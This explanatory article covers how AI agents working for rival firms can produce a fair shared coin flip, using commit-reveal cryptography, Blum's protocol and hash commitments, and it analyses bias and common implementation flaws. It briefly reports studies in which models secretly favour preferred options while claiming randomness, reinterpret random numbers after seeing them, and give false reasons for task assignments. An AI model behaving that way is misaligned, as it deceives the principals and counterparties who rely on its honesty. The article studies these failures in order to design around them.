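# How AI agents that cannot check each other can get shared randomness and fair outcomes

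## What the two agents need and what neither can see

Two-party coin flipping is the problem of producing a random result that two distant parties both accept when neither trusts the other. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, posed it with a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and must decide who gets the car. The same problem now arises between AI agents, which are programs, mostly built around a large language model, that take a goal from a person or a firm and act on it by sending messages, using websites and placing orders. Agents working for different companies will sooner or later meet, and some of the questions they have to settle will have no right answer, so any answer that both accept will do.

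Such meetings are still uncommon, but they happen. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) described agents that already negotiate supplier contracts, though the other party may well be human. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents on both sides of a staff market closed 186 deals over real goods, but they all ran on models from the same firm. Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives agents from different firms a common way to exchange information and coordinate tasks, according to Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026). Binding commitments are less advanced, and Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) judged that having agents complete purchases is not yet practical, partly because people do not trust them with money.

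### One slot, two trucks

Agents A and B come from different developers and work for rival trucking companies. Each company has a truck to unload at a warehouse that has one slot left at nine in the morning and no other until three in the afternoon. Waiting until three would cost either company $300. The warehouse will take either truck at nine, provided the two agents send it a single name.

A fair coin flip would be enough, since each company would get the slot half the time, for an average value of $150 each. A then tells B that it flipped a coin and B lost.

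In Blum's example, Bob dreads hearing almost exactly this from Alice. B learns nothing about any coin from the message, because an honest A sends it after flipping and winning, while an A under orders to get the slot sends the same words after losing the flip or without flipping at all. Supporting evidence from A doesn't help much either. A could attach a genuine log of its random number generator, but it can run the generator until it likes the result. With up to ten tries, A has a 1 − (1/2)^10, or about 99.9%, chance of getting at least one winning flip to show.

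Letting B flip instead gives B the same power. One agent also controls the outcome if each names a bit, 0 or 1, and A takes the slot when the bits match and B takes it when they differ, because whoever answers last can pick the winner after seeing the other's bit.

B wants a *shared coin*, a random bit that both parties accept and neither can steer. Steering is measured by *bias*, the difference between the probability of an outcome and its intended value, here 1/2. A coin that gives A the slot 60% of the time has a bias of 0.1 and costs B's client an average of $30 per morning. If B has only A's report of the result, the bias can be 1/2, which costs B's client the whole $150.

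### Why B cannot look inside A

B could trust A's word if it could read A's program and confirm that the program flips honestly. Several obstacles prevent this, and removing one leaves the others in place.

A's developer keeps its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that make up a language model, private because anyone who copies them has the product. Even professional auditors rarely get access to them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes outsiders as usually limited to a fixed user-facing interface, unable to control prompts or sampling or see internal logs. A's instructions are also private, since they may include the most its client would pay. Anthropic is considering digitally signed documents that would verify an agent's instructions and the rules it must follow, according to a Financial Times report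 relayed in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* Such a document would show B what A's client ordered, but not what A actually does.

Even if A's developer hands over a copy of A, B still has to know that this copy is the one now sending messages. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that those who deploy agents might claim to run one kind while using another. Customers of hosted models already face a similar problem, since a provider can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it bills for. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell a model's text from the text of its quantized copy, a version with rounded weights that is cheaper to run. Across eight such pairs and four classifiers, accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. The same set-up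 had earlier reached about 98% on the easier task of telling different models apart. Cai and colleagues also describe a provider that recognises test questions and sends only those to the genuine model, so passing the tests is very weak evidence that other questions reach that model.

Detection has improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each reply by how surprising it is under the claimed model, corrects for honest differences in settings, and counts the replies that still look odd. When a provider swapped one reply in ten, this method caught it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. It caught nothing in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. The method also needs the claimed model's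 weights, so B can use it to check open models, which anyone can download, but not private ones.

Even confirming that A runs the advertised model would not show that A is honest, because the model is only part of the agent. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) also count tools, memory and interaction history as parts of a running agent. An added instruction such as "report a win whenever we need the slot" would make an honest A dishonest without changing its weights.

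The last obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to read a large network's weights and prove from them how it will behave in every case. This would remain a problem even if B had the right weights, the right instructions and proof that both were in use. A programmer can follow ordinary software line by line, but a network has no line that determines whether it is honest about coins. B could test the network on sample inputs, but a prompt of 100 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^500 forms, so any sample will almost certainly miss a behavior that appears on only a handful of them. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents consist of code which other agents could in theory read, and that theorists have shown how such reading can build trust, but they add that it has no practical applications yet.

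A and B therefore each have to treat the other as a closed box that sends messages. Any assurance must come from those messages or from a third party.

### Three meanings of "fair"

People use "fair" for at least three properties of an interaction like this, and a procedure can have one without the others.

The agents' simplest need is an unbiased result, meaning the coin lands for A half the time, whatever either agent does. A's reported flip lacks this property.

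Cryptographers more often use "fair" for a different property, that either both sides receive the result or neither does. Suppose the coin toss works properly, but the warehouse requires both agents' signatures on the outcome. B signs first and sends its copy to A. A now has a document that binds B, while B has nothing signed by A. Even though neither agent tampered with the toss, A can submit the document if no better slot turns up and discard it if one does, which is unfair to B.

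The agents also need to agree on terms. If the nine o'clock slot were instead worth $300 to A's client and only $100 to B's, an unbiased coin would give the two clients $150 and $50 on average. The total would be $200 rather than $300 because half the time the slot would go to B's client, which values it less. If A always took the slot and paid B $100, A's client would keep $200 and B's would have $100, so each would be $50 better off than with the coin. Payments of $60 or $140 would also beat the coin for both clients. Cryptography cannot settle which payment is acceptable, so the agents need a rule for dividing the gains. The $100 payment follows the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the terms that make the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. Cognizant's arbiter, fixed code that mediates between buying and selling agents, uses the same rule to set prices.

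In the rest of the slot example, both companies value the slot at $300, so an unbiased coin also gives them reasonable terms.

### What a lost flip tells B

B learns very little from losing one flip. It would lose half the time with an honest coin and every time with a completely rigged one, so a single loss only doubles the odds of rigging. If B began with a 10% suspicion, one loss would raise it to about 18%. Ten losses in a row would raise it to about 99%, but only a greedy cheat would rig every flip. If the coin had a bias of 0.1, B would need records of roughly 150 flips to have a four-in-five chance of noticing, assuming it accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest partner. By then the bias would have cost B's client about $4,500. Many pairs of agents will also meet only once, so they could not build up such a record.

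A win doesn't show B that the flips are fair either, because a careful cheat would let B win on quiet mornings, when the slot is worth little, and rig only the flips for valuable slots.

Judging fairness from outcomes fails in bargaining too. In Anthropic's staff market, people represented by the weaker of two models got worse prices, yet they rated their deals just as fair as others rated theirs.

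B should therefore be able to verify the procedure, using messages it has received and calculations it can repeat to check that A had no opportunity to steer the flip. B has no reason to trust the coin if it can't check this, even when B wins. Once the check passes, B has good reason to accept a loss, even a tenth in a row, which a fair coin produces on average once in 1,024 runs of ten flips.

### The tools, in plain words

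When the agents name bits in turn, the last to answer has the advantage of seeing the other's choice. A *commitment* removes that advantage. It is a message that fixes a value but keeps it secret until the sender opens it, like a note in a sealed envelope that the other party holds. The receiver must not be able to read the value early, which cryptographers call *hiding*, and the sender must not be able to change it later, which they call *binding*. Blum's solution to the telephone problem works on this principle.

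A digital envelope is sealed by arithmetic that is hard to undo. With unlimited computing power, one side or the other could defeat it, either by working out the contents or by finding a second way to open it. Its safety rests on a *computational bound*, an assumed limit on how much computing a party can do in the time available. Blum explicitly assumed that nobody in 1980 could factor a product of two 80-digit primes within five years, even with 1,000 Cray-1 supercomputers, except for a negligible fraction of such products. Partly for that reason, he set a five-year limit on bringing disputes to court. The slot requires much less, because the seal only has to hold until A and B finish their exchange, which might take ten seconds.

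*Quitting*, or aborting, means stopping a protocol before its end, often after learning the result before the other party does. Suppose A sees that it has lost, goes silent, then blames the connection and asks for another flip. If B agrees, A gets two chances at the slot and wins with probability 3/4, a bias of 1/4, even though each flip was honest. Commitments alone do not prevent this. Blum relied on a judge who could force a party that tried to quit to complete the protocol.

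A judge is one example of a *trusted third party*: a person, institution, network or machine that both sides rely on for a stated property. The trust covers only that property. Blum also allowed for an intermediary who picks the large number used in the coin flips. The parties trust him only to pick it by the rules and keep its factors secret. Chan and colleagues describe other outside supports with similarly narrow jobs, such as a certifier who vouches for particular properties of an agent, or a service that ties an agent to a legal person who can be held responsible for its actions. If A and B both trust the warehouse to flip the coin itself, they should let it. Most of the difficulty then disappears, but they may not have that trust if the warehouse could favour one customer over another.

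### What to settle before the first message

Which of these tools A and B need depends on their situation, and the agents (or the people who deploy them) should agree on the relevant facts in advance.

| Question | Answer for the slot | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake? | $300 for each client | How much delay, computing and outside help is worth paying for |
| Which outcome does each side prefer? | Each prefers the slot, and both know it | In which direction each agent needs protection from bias |
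| Who may quit, and when? | Either, until the warehouse closes bookings at eight | What must happen if one of them goes silent |
| Whom do both trust, and for what? | The warehouse, to keep time and record messages | Which jobs can go to an outsider |

The question about preferences is the easiest to skip, but answering it can save a lot of work. When both agents are known to want the slot, B only needs to be sure that A cannot bias the coin in A's favor, and it doesn't matter if A can lose on purpose. They can also agree that whoever goes silent loses the slot.

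The rule stops working if an agent's preferences differ from what the rule assumes. A's client may have found another dock overnight and now want only to keep B's truck waiting, in which case A loses nothing by going silent. The agents also have to agree on the rule before the flip, because an agent that has just learned it lost will have a reason to dispute what counts as a dropped connection.

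## Getting random bits on one's own side

To flip a coin that neither agent can steer, a protocol usually has each agent privately generate a random bit and then combines the two. Each agent therefore needs a decent random bit of its own. The obvious method, having each agent ask its own language model to pick 0 or 1 at random, works badly.

For each token a language model writes, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and ordinary software draws one according to those probabilities. The draw itself can be properly random, but the probabilities come from training, which did nothing in particular to make "heads" and "tails" equally likely. An agent that flips a coin by writing one of those words therefore gets a biased result and doesn't know the odds.

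### Deciding to flip, and flipping

An agent can fail to randomise because it draws badly or because it doesn't draw at all. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separated these two failures with a racing game. Two models each had seven horses of different speeds. In each round, both raced a horse they had not yet used, and the faster horse won the point. Picking at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy, because a player who does so breaks even on average whatever the opponent does. Before every round, software drew a horse at random for each model and showed it to that model alone, so a model could randomise just by accepting the suggestion.

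The weaker of the five models played by fixed habits regardless of the prompt, and one kept sending out its fastest horse early. The stronger models tended to follow the random suggestion when the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium. But they returned to fixed play against weak opponents and exploited them. Each pair of models played only ten tournaments per prompt, so these results are rough.

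It is sensible to stop randomising to beat a weak opponent in a race, but B needs to guard against this in a coin toss. A and B should write the flip into their protocol, so that neither model decides at the time whether to randomise. They then still need a way to draw the random bits.

### How well models draw

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested whether 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could draw 1,000 values from each of 15 probability distributions. In batch mode, a model wrote all 1,000 values in one reply. In independent mode, it answered 1,000 separate requests with no memory of the others. A model passed a distribution if a standard test at the 1% level found no significant difference between its draws and that distribution. The median pass rate in batch mode was 7%, or one distribution in 15, and the best model passed 40%. In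 independent mode, 10 of the 11 models passed none of the distributions.

Most of those distributions are harder than a coin. The case closest to the slot is a weighted coin that should give 1 on 70% of flips. With independent requests, eight of the 11 models missed that target by at least 27 percentage points. Several missed by about 30, which is roughly the error a model would make by always answering 1.

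An agent that needs one bit for one meeting is in the independent case. Batch mode does better because the model can see its earlier answers and compensate for them, but this doesn't help against an opponent. For example, a reply that strictly alternated heads and tails would pass a frequency test, but anyone who had seen one flip could predict the next.

A model's odds of choosing heads also change with the wording of the prompt. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked seven models to simulate a fair coin in four languages. GPT 5.1 gave heads 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave heads 70% of the time in English, split evenly in Spanish and produced the same side in every Chinese trial. Each figure rests on 50 flips with reasoning switched off. A fair coin gives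 between 36% and 64% heads in most runs of 50 flips, so the 54% does not show that GPT 5.1 is fair in Chinese, but 84% is far outside the range. This sensitivity is also a security risk, because if A draws its bit in the same conversation in which it deals with B, B's messages are part of the prompt, and B may be able to shift A's odds by choosing its words.

Newer models still have this problem. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, set 448 sampling problems and took 100 independent draws on each. They counted a problem as solved unless a deliberately lenient test rejected the draws. GPT-5.4 solved 15.18% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 4.7%, while Qwen-3.5-2B, a far smaller model, solved 17.67%. No model reached 40%. These scores are with reasoning off, and turning it on raised them only somewhat.

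More worrying for an agent with a client, models asked to choose at random can favor the options they prefer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100, then asked the same models in fresh conversations to choose between two of the activities completely at random. GPT-5.5 tended to choose the activity it had rated higher. Across the activities, its ratings and selection rates had a correlation of 0.82, while a fair coin would give about zero. Models mostly presented these choices as random. Among the models shown, only Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at maximum reasoning effort had no measurable bias toward activities they had rated higher. A's model has been told that its client wants the nine o'clock slot, which is a stronger reason to favor one outcome than a preference among leisure activities.

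Betley and colleagues then supplied randomness from outside. They gave GPT-5.5 a tool that returned the time to the microsecond. The model used it in every response, yet the correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often chose its rule for turning the number into a choice *after* seeing the number. Claude Opus 4.7, at a slightly lower reasoning setting, did the same when choosing between climbing Mount Baldy, which it had rated 73, and going to a nightclub, which it had rated 20.5. In one run it assigned even numbers to the mountain and got an even number. In another, where that rule would have picked the nightclub, it used a different rule and again chose the mountain. A tool that returned heads or tails lowered GPT-5.5's correlation to 0.14, perhaps because assigning heads to the first option is such a natural rule that the model has little room to reinterpret the result.

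### Prompting around the problem

Several groups have tried to get better draws from the model by prompting alone. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) adapted rejection sampling, a classical way to turn draws from one distribution into draws from another. Suppose the target is a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.75. Code flips a fair coin and shows the model the result. The model should accept every 1 and a third of the 0s, and code flips again after each rejection. Accepted 1s then make up half of all flips and accepted 0s a sixth, which gives the desired ratio of three to one.

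Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 70B on 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1 and added up the errors. The total fell from 19.81 with direct prompting to 6.08 with the method, or from an average of about 20 percentage points per target to about six. The method doesn't help A and B, because their target is 1/2 and code already supplies a coin with that probability, so the correct rule is to accept every flip. Xiao and colleagues agree that an external sampler is enough when the agent can call one, but they are interested in settings where it can't.

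*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no outside randomness. The model writes two "random" strings of 16 characters, shuffles each, and compares them position by position. It records a 1 where the first string's character has the higher code number and a 0 otherwise. The strings are far from random, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters. But if both strings have the same biases and are otherwise independent, each is equally likely to have the higher character. Only ties, which count as 0, make the bits uneven. A model that uses only 29 characters will produce ties at least one time in 29, so its bits will be 1 at most 48.3% of the time.

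The method then turns the 16 bits into a number between 0 and 1 and converts that into a draw from the target distribution. Error was measured as the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the draws and the target. Across five models and five distributions, the method came closest to the target in 24 of 25 settings. For Claude Opus 4.6 drawing evenly between 0 and 1, the gap fell from 0.717 to 0.141. But a correct generator would stay below 0.096 in 95% of runs of the same size, and Claude's average gap exceeded this on all five distributions.

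Guo and colleagues rule the method out for security and for anything with direct financial stakes, which includes a $300 slot, because an adversary who knows enough about the prompt could predict the strings. A simpler problem is that the model sees the first string when it writes the second, so it can choose the second to produce a particular bit.

Strong models can also work through a random number algorithm in their reasoning. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that they do this fairly well, but that it takes a lot of compute. The algorithm still needs a starting number, called a seed, and the original problem returns if the model invents the seed itself.

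### Calling a generator instead

In practice, an agent can get random bits by having its software call the operating system's random generator. The generator gathers unpredictable physical details, such as the exact timing of hardware events, into a secret internal state and computes bits from it. In Python, `secrets.randbits(1)` returns one bit. Zhao and colleagues note that models commonly write code that calls `numpy.random` instead. `numpy.random` is fine for simulations, but it was not designed to stop an opponent from predicting the next value from earlier ones.

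The results with the clock tool show that agents need more than the tool call. They must fix the meaning of 0 and 1 before anyone draws, and the code that draws the bit should pass it straight into the protocol. If the bit goes back through the model first, the model can reinterpret it or ask for another.

A can check all of this on its own machine, but B cannot check any of it. To B, a bit from the system generator looks the same as one that A's model picked to suit its client, and A can still discard draws it dislikes. B also cannot tell whether A chose its rule before or after the draw.

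### Testing a coin from outside

B might hope to catch a bad coin from its record, with the same 5% risk of a false accusation and 80% chance of detection as before. Suppose A supplies a coin that favours A 55% of the time. In a fair run of n flips, the share of wins varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. In a biased run, it varies around 55% with a standard deviation of √(0.55 × 0.45)/√n. B's alarm threshold has to lie 1.96 standard deviations from 50% to limit false accusations, and 0.84 standard deviations below 55% to catch the cheat often enough. Both fit into the gap of 0.05 when

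n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780.

Over 780 flips, B expects A to win 390 and raises the alarm if A wins 418 or more, or 362 or fewer. At one flip per morning, that takes more than two years.

The number of flips needed grows with the inverse square of the bias, so halving the bias roughly quadruples the flips. B needs somewhat fewer if it tests only for bias in A's favor, which lowers the 1.96 to 1.64. The last column shows how much B's client should expect to lose while B collects the shorter record.

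| A's chance of winning | Flips, watching both directions | Flips, watching only for A's favor | Cost to B's client meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 190 | about 150 | $4,500 |
| 55% | about 780 | about 620 | $9,300 |
| 51% | about 19,600 | about 15,500 | $46,500 |

These tests are worth running on one's own generator, where the likely problem is a fault. They would usually detect a coin as lopsided as GPT 5.1's in English within about 20 flips. Against an opponent, the tests are slow and, worse, can be defeated. A can compute its flips from a secret seed with a good pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output nobody without the seed can feasibly tell from real randomness. The flips will pass every test B can run about as often as a fair coin's would, yet A knows all of them in advance.

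A can use that knowledge and still keep an even record. Suppose A's client has perishable cargo on three of the next ten mornings and B doesn't know which. A tries seeds until it finds one that gives it those three mornings and two of the other seven, so that each agent wins five. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips, 21 fit, so A needs about 49 seeds on average, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

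### Adding a bit of one's own

B can do better by contributing its own bit than by inspecting A's. Each agent supplies one bit, and as before, A takes the slot if the bits match. Cryptographers call this way of combining two bits *exclusive or*. The result is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

Suppose A's bit is 1 with probability 1/2 + α and B's is 1 with probability 1/2 + β, so that α and β are the two biases. The bits differ if A has 1 and B has 0, or the reverse. If they are independent, the probabilities multiply:

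P(differ) = (1/2 + α)(1/2 − β) + (1/2 − α)(1/2 + β) = 1/2 − 2αβ.

The combined coin therefore has a bias of 2αβ, ignoring signs. If either α or β is zero, the coin is exactly fair, however biased the other bit is. Even if A sends 1 every morning, so that α is 1/2, the combined bias is only β, the bias of B's own generator. B no longer has to know how A draws its bit. A gets the same protection, provided it keeps its bit unpredictable to B.

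Combining two poor sources still gives a poor source. If both agents asked GPT 5.1 in English and got heads 84% of the time, each bit would have a bias of 0.34, and the combined bit would have a bias of about 0.23. A would win 73% of mornings, which would cost B's client about $69 a morning. If B switched to a generator with a bias of 0.001, the combined bias would drop to 0.00068 and the cost to about 20 cents a morning, even if A changed nothing.

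All of this depends on the two bits being independent, because the derivation multiplies their probabilities. If A sees B's bit before answering, A can copy it and win every time. If B's bits are fair, A's copies are also fair, so testing either series alone reveals no bias, even though the combined coin has the maximum bias of 1/2. If A sees B's bit on only one morning in five and guesses on the rest, it still wins 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time.

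Independence can also fail by accident. Two agents that start from copies of the same saved machine may begin with the same generator state and draw identical bits, which would also give A every slot. Each side can prevent this by drawing fresh randomness after starting up. Preventing A from seeing B's bit too early requires both sides to cooperate, usually through a commitment.

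## Flipping a shared coin by committing and revealing

The two agents' messages never arrive at the same moment, so one agent has to go first and must commit to its bit without revealing it. Blum did this in 1981 with ordinary arithmetic on very large numbers. Agents today would use a hash function, which is simpler to run, but Blum's method makes it easier to see why the sender cannot change its bit later.

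### Blum's protocol

Blum begins with a *one-way function*, a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A picks a number x and sends f(x), B guesses whether x is even or odd, and A then sends x so that B can check the result. But a function that is infeasible to reverse can still reveal part of its input. If f(x) reveals the last digit of x, B wins every time. Blum therefore looked for a function where the value A sends fits both answers equally well, so that B cannot learn the answer from it.

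Blum used the remainders of squares. B multiplies two secret primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends A the product n. Blum's primes had 80 digits, but with 7 and 11, n is 77. A picks a number x, squares it, divides the square by n and sends B the remainder.

Suppose A picks x = 5 and sends 25. Four numbers below 77 have a square that leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 77: 5, 72, 16 and 61. For example, 16² is 256, which is 3 × 77 + 25. B knows the primes and can work out all four roots, but cannot tell which one A picked.

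B now guesses the *Jacobi symbol* of A's number x, which is either +1 or −1. Anyone who has x and n can compute it quickly, even without the primes. With the primes, this small case can be done by hand using two tests. x passes the test for 7 if dividing it by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 4, and the test for 11 if dividing it by 11 leaves 1, 3, 4, 5 or 9. These are the remainders that square numbers leave, apart from 0. The symbol is +1 if x passes both tests or neither, and −1 if it passes exactly one. The number 5 passes only the test for 11, so its symbol is −1. The symbol for 72 is also −1, while 16 and 61 both have +1. Since two of the four roots have +1 and two have −1, B has exactly a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly, however much computing power it has.

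Let B take the slot if it guesses right, and suppose it guesses −1. A has lost. An honest A sends 5, and B squares it, gets 25, computes the symbol and takes the slot. A dishonest A would like to send 16 or 61, which also square to 25 but have the symbol +1. It can easily find 72, which is 77 − 5, but that has the same symbol as 5. If A could find 16, it could also compute

16² − 5² = (16 − 5)(16 + 5) = 11 × 21 = 3 × 77.

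The product of 11 and 21 is a multiple of 77, but neither number is, so each must be divisible by one of the two primes. The greatest common divisor of 16 − 5 and 77 is 11, and a computer can find such divisors quickly even for 160-digit numbers. Any method that let A switch its answer would therefore also factor n, which Blum assumed to be infeasible for numbers that large.

A's worry is that B, who chose n, could have picked one that gives away the symbol. If both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, all the roots of a square have the same symbol. For example, if B sent n = 65, which is 5 × 13, and A picked 2 and sent 4, the roots would be 2, 28, 37 and 63, all with the symbol +1. B, knowing the primes, could compute one root and guess the symbol right every time.

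In Blum's protocol, A tests n before the first flip. A checks that n leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and B sends 80 squares. A replies with 80 random signs, and B must return a root of each square whose Jacobi symbol has the requested sign. An honest B can always do this, but a B whose squares each allow only one sign passes with probability 1/2^80. B has to choose the squares itself, because if A chose 25, already knowing the root 5, and then asked for a root with the symbol +1, B's answer would let A factor n. Once n has passed, the agents can use it for any number of flips, and Blum's protocol handles 80 flips in each set of messages.

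Blum's commitment is *hiding* even against a B with unlimited computing power, provided n is sound, but it is *binding* only as long as A cannot factor n. A can also delay opening the commitment. Until A opens it, A has bits that B knows are random but cannot see. Blum invented the protocol mainly for this purpose.

### The same coin with a hash

A *hash function* such as SHA-256 turns an input of any length into a short string, 256 bits long for SHA-256. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody knows a feasible way to recover an unpredictable input from its hash or to find two inputs with the same hash. A can therefore commit to a bit by hashing it together with a *nonce*, a long random number used only once, and sending the result. Each message should also carry a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key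 can check.

For the nine o'clock slot, the exchange runs as follows.

1. A and B both sign a session record. It gives their public keys, a session number that they have never used before, the slot at stake, and the rule that A takes the slot if the bits match and B takes it if they differ.
2. A draws a bit and a nonce of at least 128 bits from its system generator. It hashes the session record, its own name, the bit and the nonce together, then signs the hash and sends it.
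3. B draws its own bit and sends it openly, in a signed message that repeats the session number and A's hash.
4. A sends its bit and its nonce.
5. B recomputes the hash and compares it with the one from step 2. Both agents combine the bits, look up the outcome and keep all the messages.

If A drew 1 and B sends 0, the bits differ and B takes the slot. B can safely send its bit in the open because A's is already fixed. A sees the result before B does and may be tempted to go silent, so the session record must also specify what happens if A goes silent. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) calls going silent in this way the generic attack on such schemes.

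The hash is hiding because B would have to guess the nonce to test whether the bit is 0 or 1. It is binding because, to change the bit, A would need to find a second input that contains the other bit and gives the same hash.

Hyperledger's *Aries RFC 0193* already specifies a coin flip for software agents. The committing agent, called the recorder, attaches the same random value to the words "win" and "lose", hashes both, and sends the two hashes in random order. The other agent, the caller, picks one. The recorder then reveals the random value, and the caller must check that it reproduces both hashes. If the caller checked only the hash it picked, the recorder could cheat by sending two losing hashes.

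### Choosing among more than two options

The agents may need uneven odds. Suppose B's client had the slot last week, and the agents agree that A should get it this time with probability 2/3. They can write a list of three entries, with A at positions 0 and 1 and B at position 2, and draw a position at random.

Silva, Simplicio and colleagues (2020), in *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems*, designed such a draw for assigning judges and jurors. Each participant commits to a number from 0 to n − 1, where n is the length of the list. After opening the commitments, they add the numbers, divide by n and take the entry at the position given by the remainder. With three entries, if A and B both draw 2, the sum is 4, the remainder is 1, and A gets the slot. Whatever A's number is, B's three possible numbers lead to three different positions, so if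 B draws uniformly, each position is equally likely. The same method handles any fractions. For four judges with chances of 1/6, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/3, the list has 12 entries, and the judges get two, three, three and four of them, respectively.

A small error in the range of numbers participants can choose from biases the result. The protocol's formula lets each participant choose any number from 0 to n, but the proof excludes n. With three entries, a programmer who followed the formula would have each agent draw from 0, 1, 2 and 3. Position 0 would then come up 37.5% of the time instead of a third of the time, even if both agents were honest.

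The remainder method can also favor one option when the agents start from random bits. A random byte has 256 possible values. When divided by three, 86 of them leave a remainder of 0, 85 leave 1, and 85 leave 2. Keybase (2019), a messaging app with a built-in coin flip, avoids this by discarding some values. For three options, it would take two bits, which give a number from 0 to 3, and draw again if the number is 3.

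Drawing again must not give anyone another chance to influence the result. In Keybase's protocol, the participants combine 32-byte secrets into one shared key, and an encryption algorithm expands that key into a long stream of random-looking bits. Each redraw uses the next bits of the stream, so the revealed secrets determine every redraw in advance. The participants can also use the stream to shuffle a pack of cards.

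Larger lists can also break binding if the software joins the number and the nonce without a separator. Option 1 with a nonce beginning 7302 then gives the same text as option 17 with a nonce beginning 302, so the hashes are identical and A can open its commitment as either option. Giving every field a fixed length prevents this.

### How the flip goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to leave out the nonce. B can then hash the session record with 0 and with 1, see which result matches A's commitment, and pick its own bit to win. Consensys' *Public on-chain Data* gives the example of rock-paper-scissors players who commit to a hash of their move alone. The hash of "rock" is always the same string, so anyone who has seen it once will recognise it.

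A short nonce is hardly better than none. A graphics card can try all of the roughly four billion values of a 32-bit nonce within seconds. Hyperledger's protocol recommends a type of identifier with 122 random bits as the nonce but has agents accept other types, including one built from the clock and the machine's network address. An agent that used the clock-based type would make its own commitment much easier to guess. In each of these cases, the missing, short or predictable nonce is plain once A opens its commitment, but by then B may have won.

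#### Copied commitments

When three or more parties flip a coin together, they usually all commit before anyone opens, and two agents may use software written for that case. This lets A cheat without learning anything about B's bit in advance. A waits for B's commitment and sends the identical string as its own. When B opens, A repeats B's bit and nonce, and the check succeeds. The two bits always match, so their exclusive or is 0 and A takes the slot every morning.

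A participant in a code-audit contest found this flaw in a game described in CodeHawks' *Rock Paper Scissors* (2025). An attacker could copy the other player's commitment before the network had processed it, and then copy the opening, so that every round ended in a tie. The proposed fix was to include the player's address in the hash. A copied hash would then contain the wrong address, so the copier could not open it.

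Signatures alone do not prevent copying, since A can sign B's hash with its own key. Silva and colleagues require signed commitments, but the hash covers the draw but not the sender's identity. They argue that one honest participant keeps the draw fair even if all the others collude, but copying breaks that guarantee. Suppose there are two candidates and three participants, one of them honest. One conspirator copies the honest participant's commitment, and the other commits to a number of its choice. The honest number now counts twice, so it does not affect the remainder after division by two, and the second conspirator decides the result.

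Two identical commitments in one session indicate copying, since honest agents with 128-bit nonces would practically never produce them. But checking for duplicates does not protect every kind of commitment. Suppose both agents use Blum's squares with n = 77, chosen by someone else. B commits to 5 by sending 25. A multiplies this by 4 to get 100, then sends 23, the remainder after dividing by 77. Once B opens with 5, A opens with 10, whose square also leaves 23. Doubling a number reverses its symbol when n is 77, so A's symbol is always the opposite of B's, although the two commitments look unrelated. Cryptographers call commitments that allow this *malleable*. Nobody has published a comparable attack on a SHA-256 commitment with fixed-length fields and the sender's name inside. Two agents can also avoid the problem by having only A commit, as in the steps above.

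#### Rules chosen afterwards

If the agents flip before agreeing what 0 means, either of them can then pick the meaning that suits it, as the models in Betley and colleagues' tests did. It may also invent a reason for its choice.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a simulated office in which AI agents divided up project work for employees. Some employees had told friends privately that they wanted to avoid a certain colleague. Of the 135 agents on open-weight models that pursued this wish, 107 gave false or misleading reasons for the assignment they wanted, although nobody had told them to deceive. It is better to divide the work in a way that leaves agents nothing to argue about.

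The order of a list matters in the same way. Silva and colleagues have the participants sort the candidates by a fixed identifier, such as a social security number, because otherwise anyone who could reorder the list after the draw could choose the winner. In Hyperledger's protocol, the proposal names the decision and states what happens if either side wins. If A's hash also covers this text, as in step 2, any later change to the rule will make the check in step 5 fail. A rule that first appears in the transcript after B has sent its bit is a sign of trouble.

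#### Old messages in a new session

If A won on Monday and the messages name no date or session, A can show the warehouse Monday's signed transcript as Tuesday's, and every signature in it will be genuine. To prevent this, Blum's messages repeat n and the squares, and Keybase's commitments cover details of the particular flip.

Silva and colleagues number the draws within each court case, so the first draw in case 123.456-7 is 123.456-7#0. In a similar protocol from Lalev's *Distributed Random Number Generation for the Needs of Public Governance* (2018), every participant keeps a register of past draws and stops if a message arrives with the wrong number. Participants can recognize an old message because its number is already in the register.

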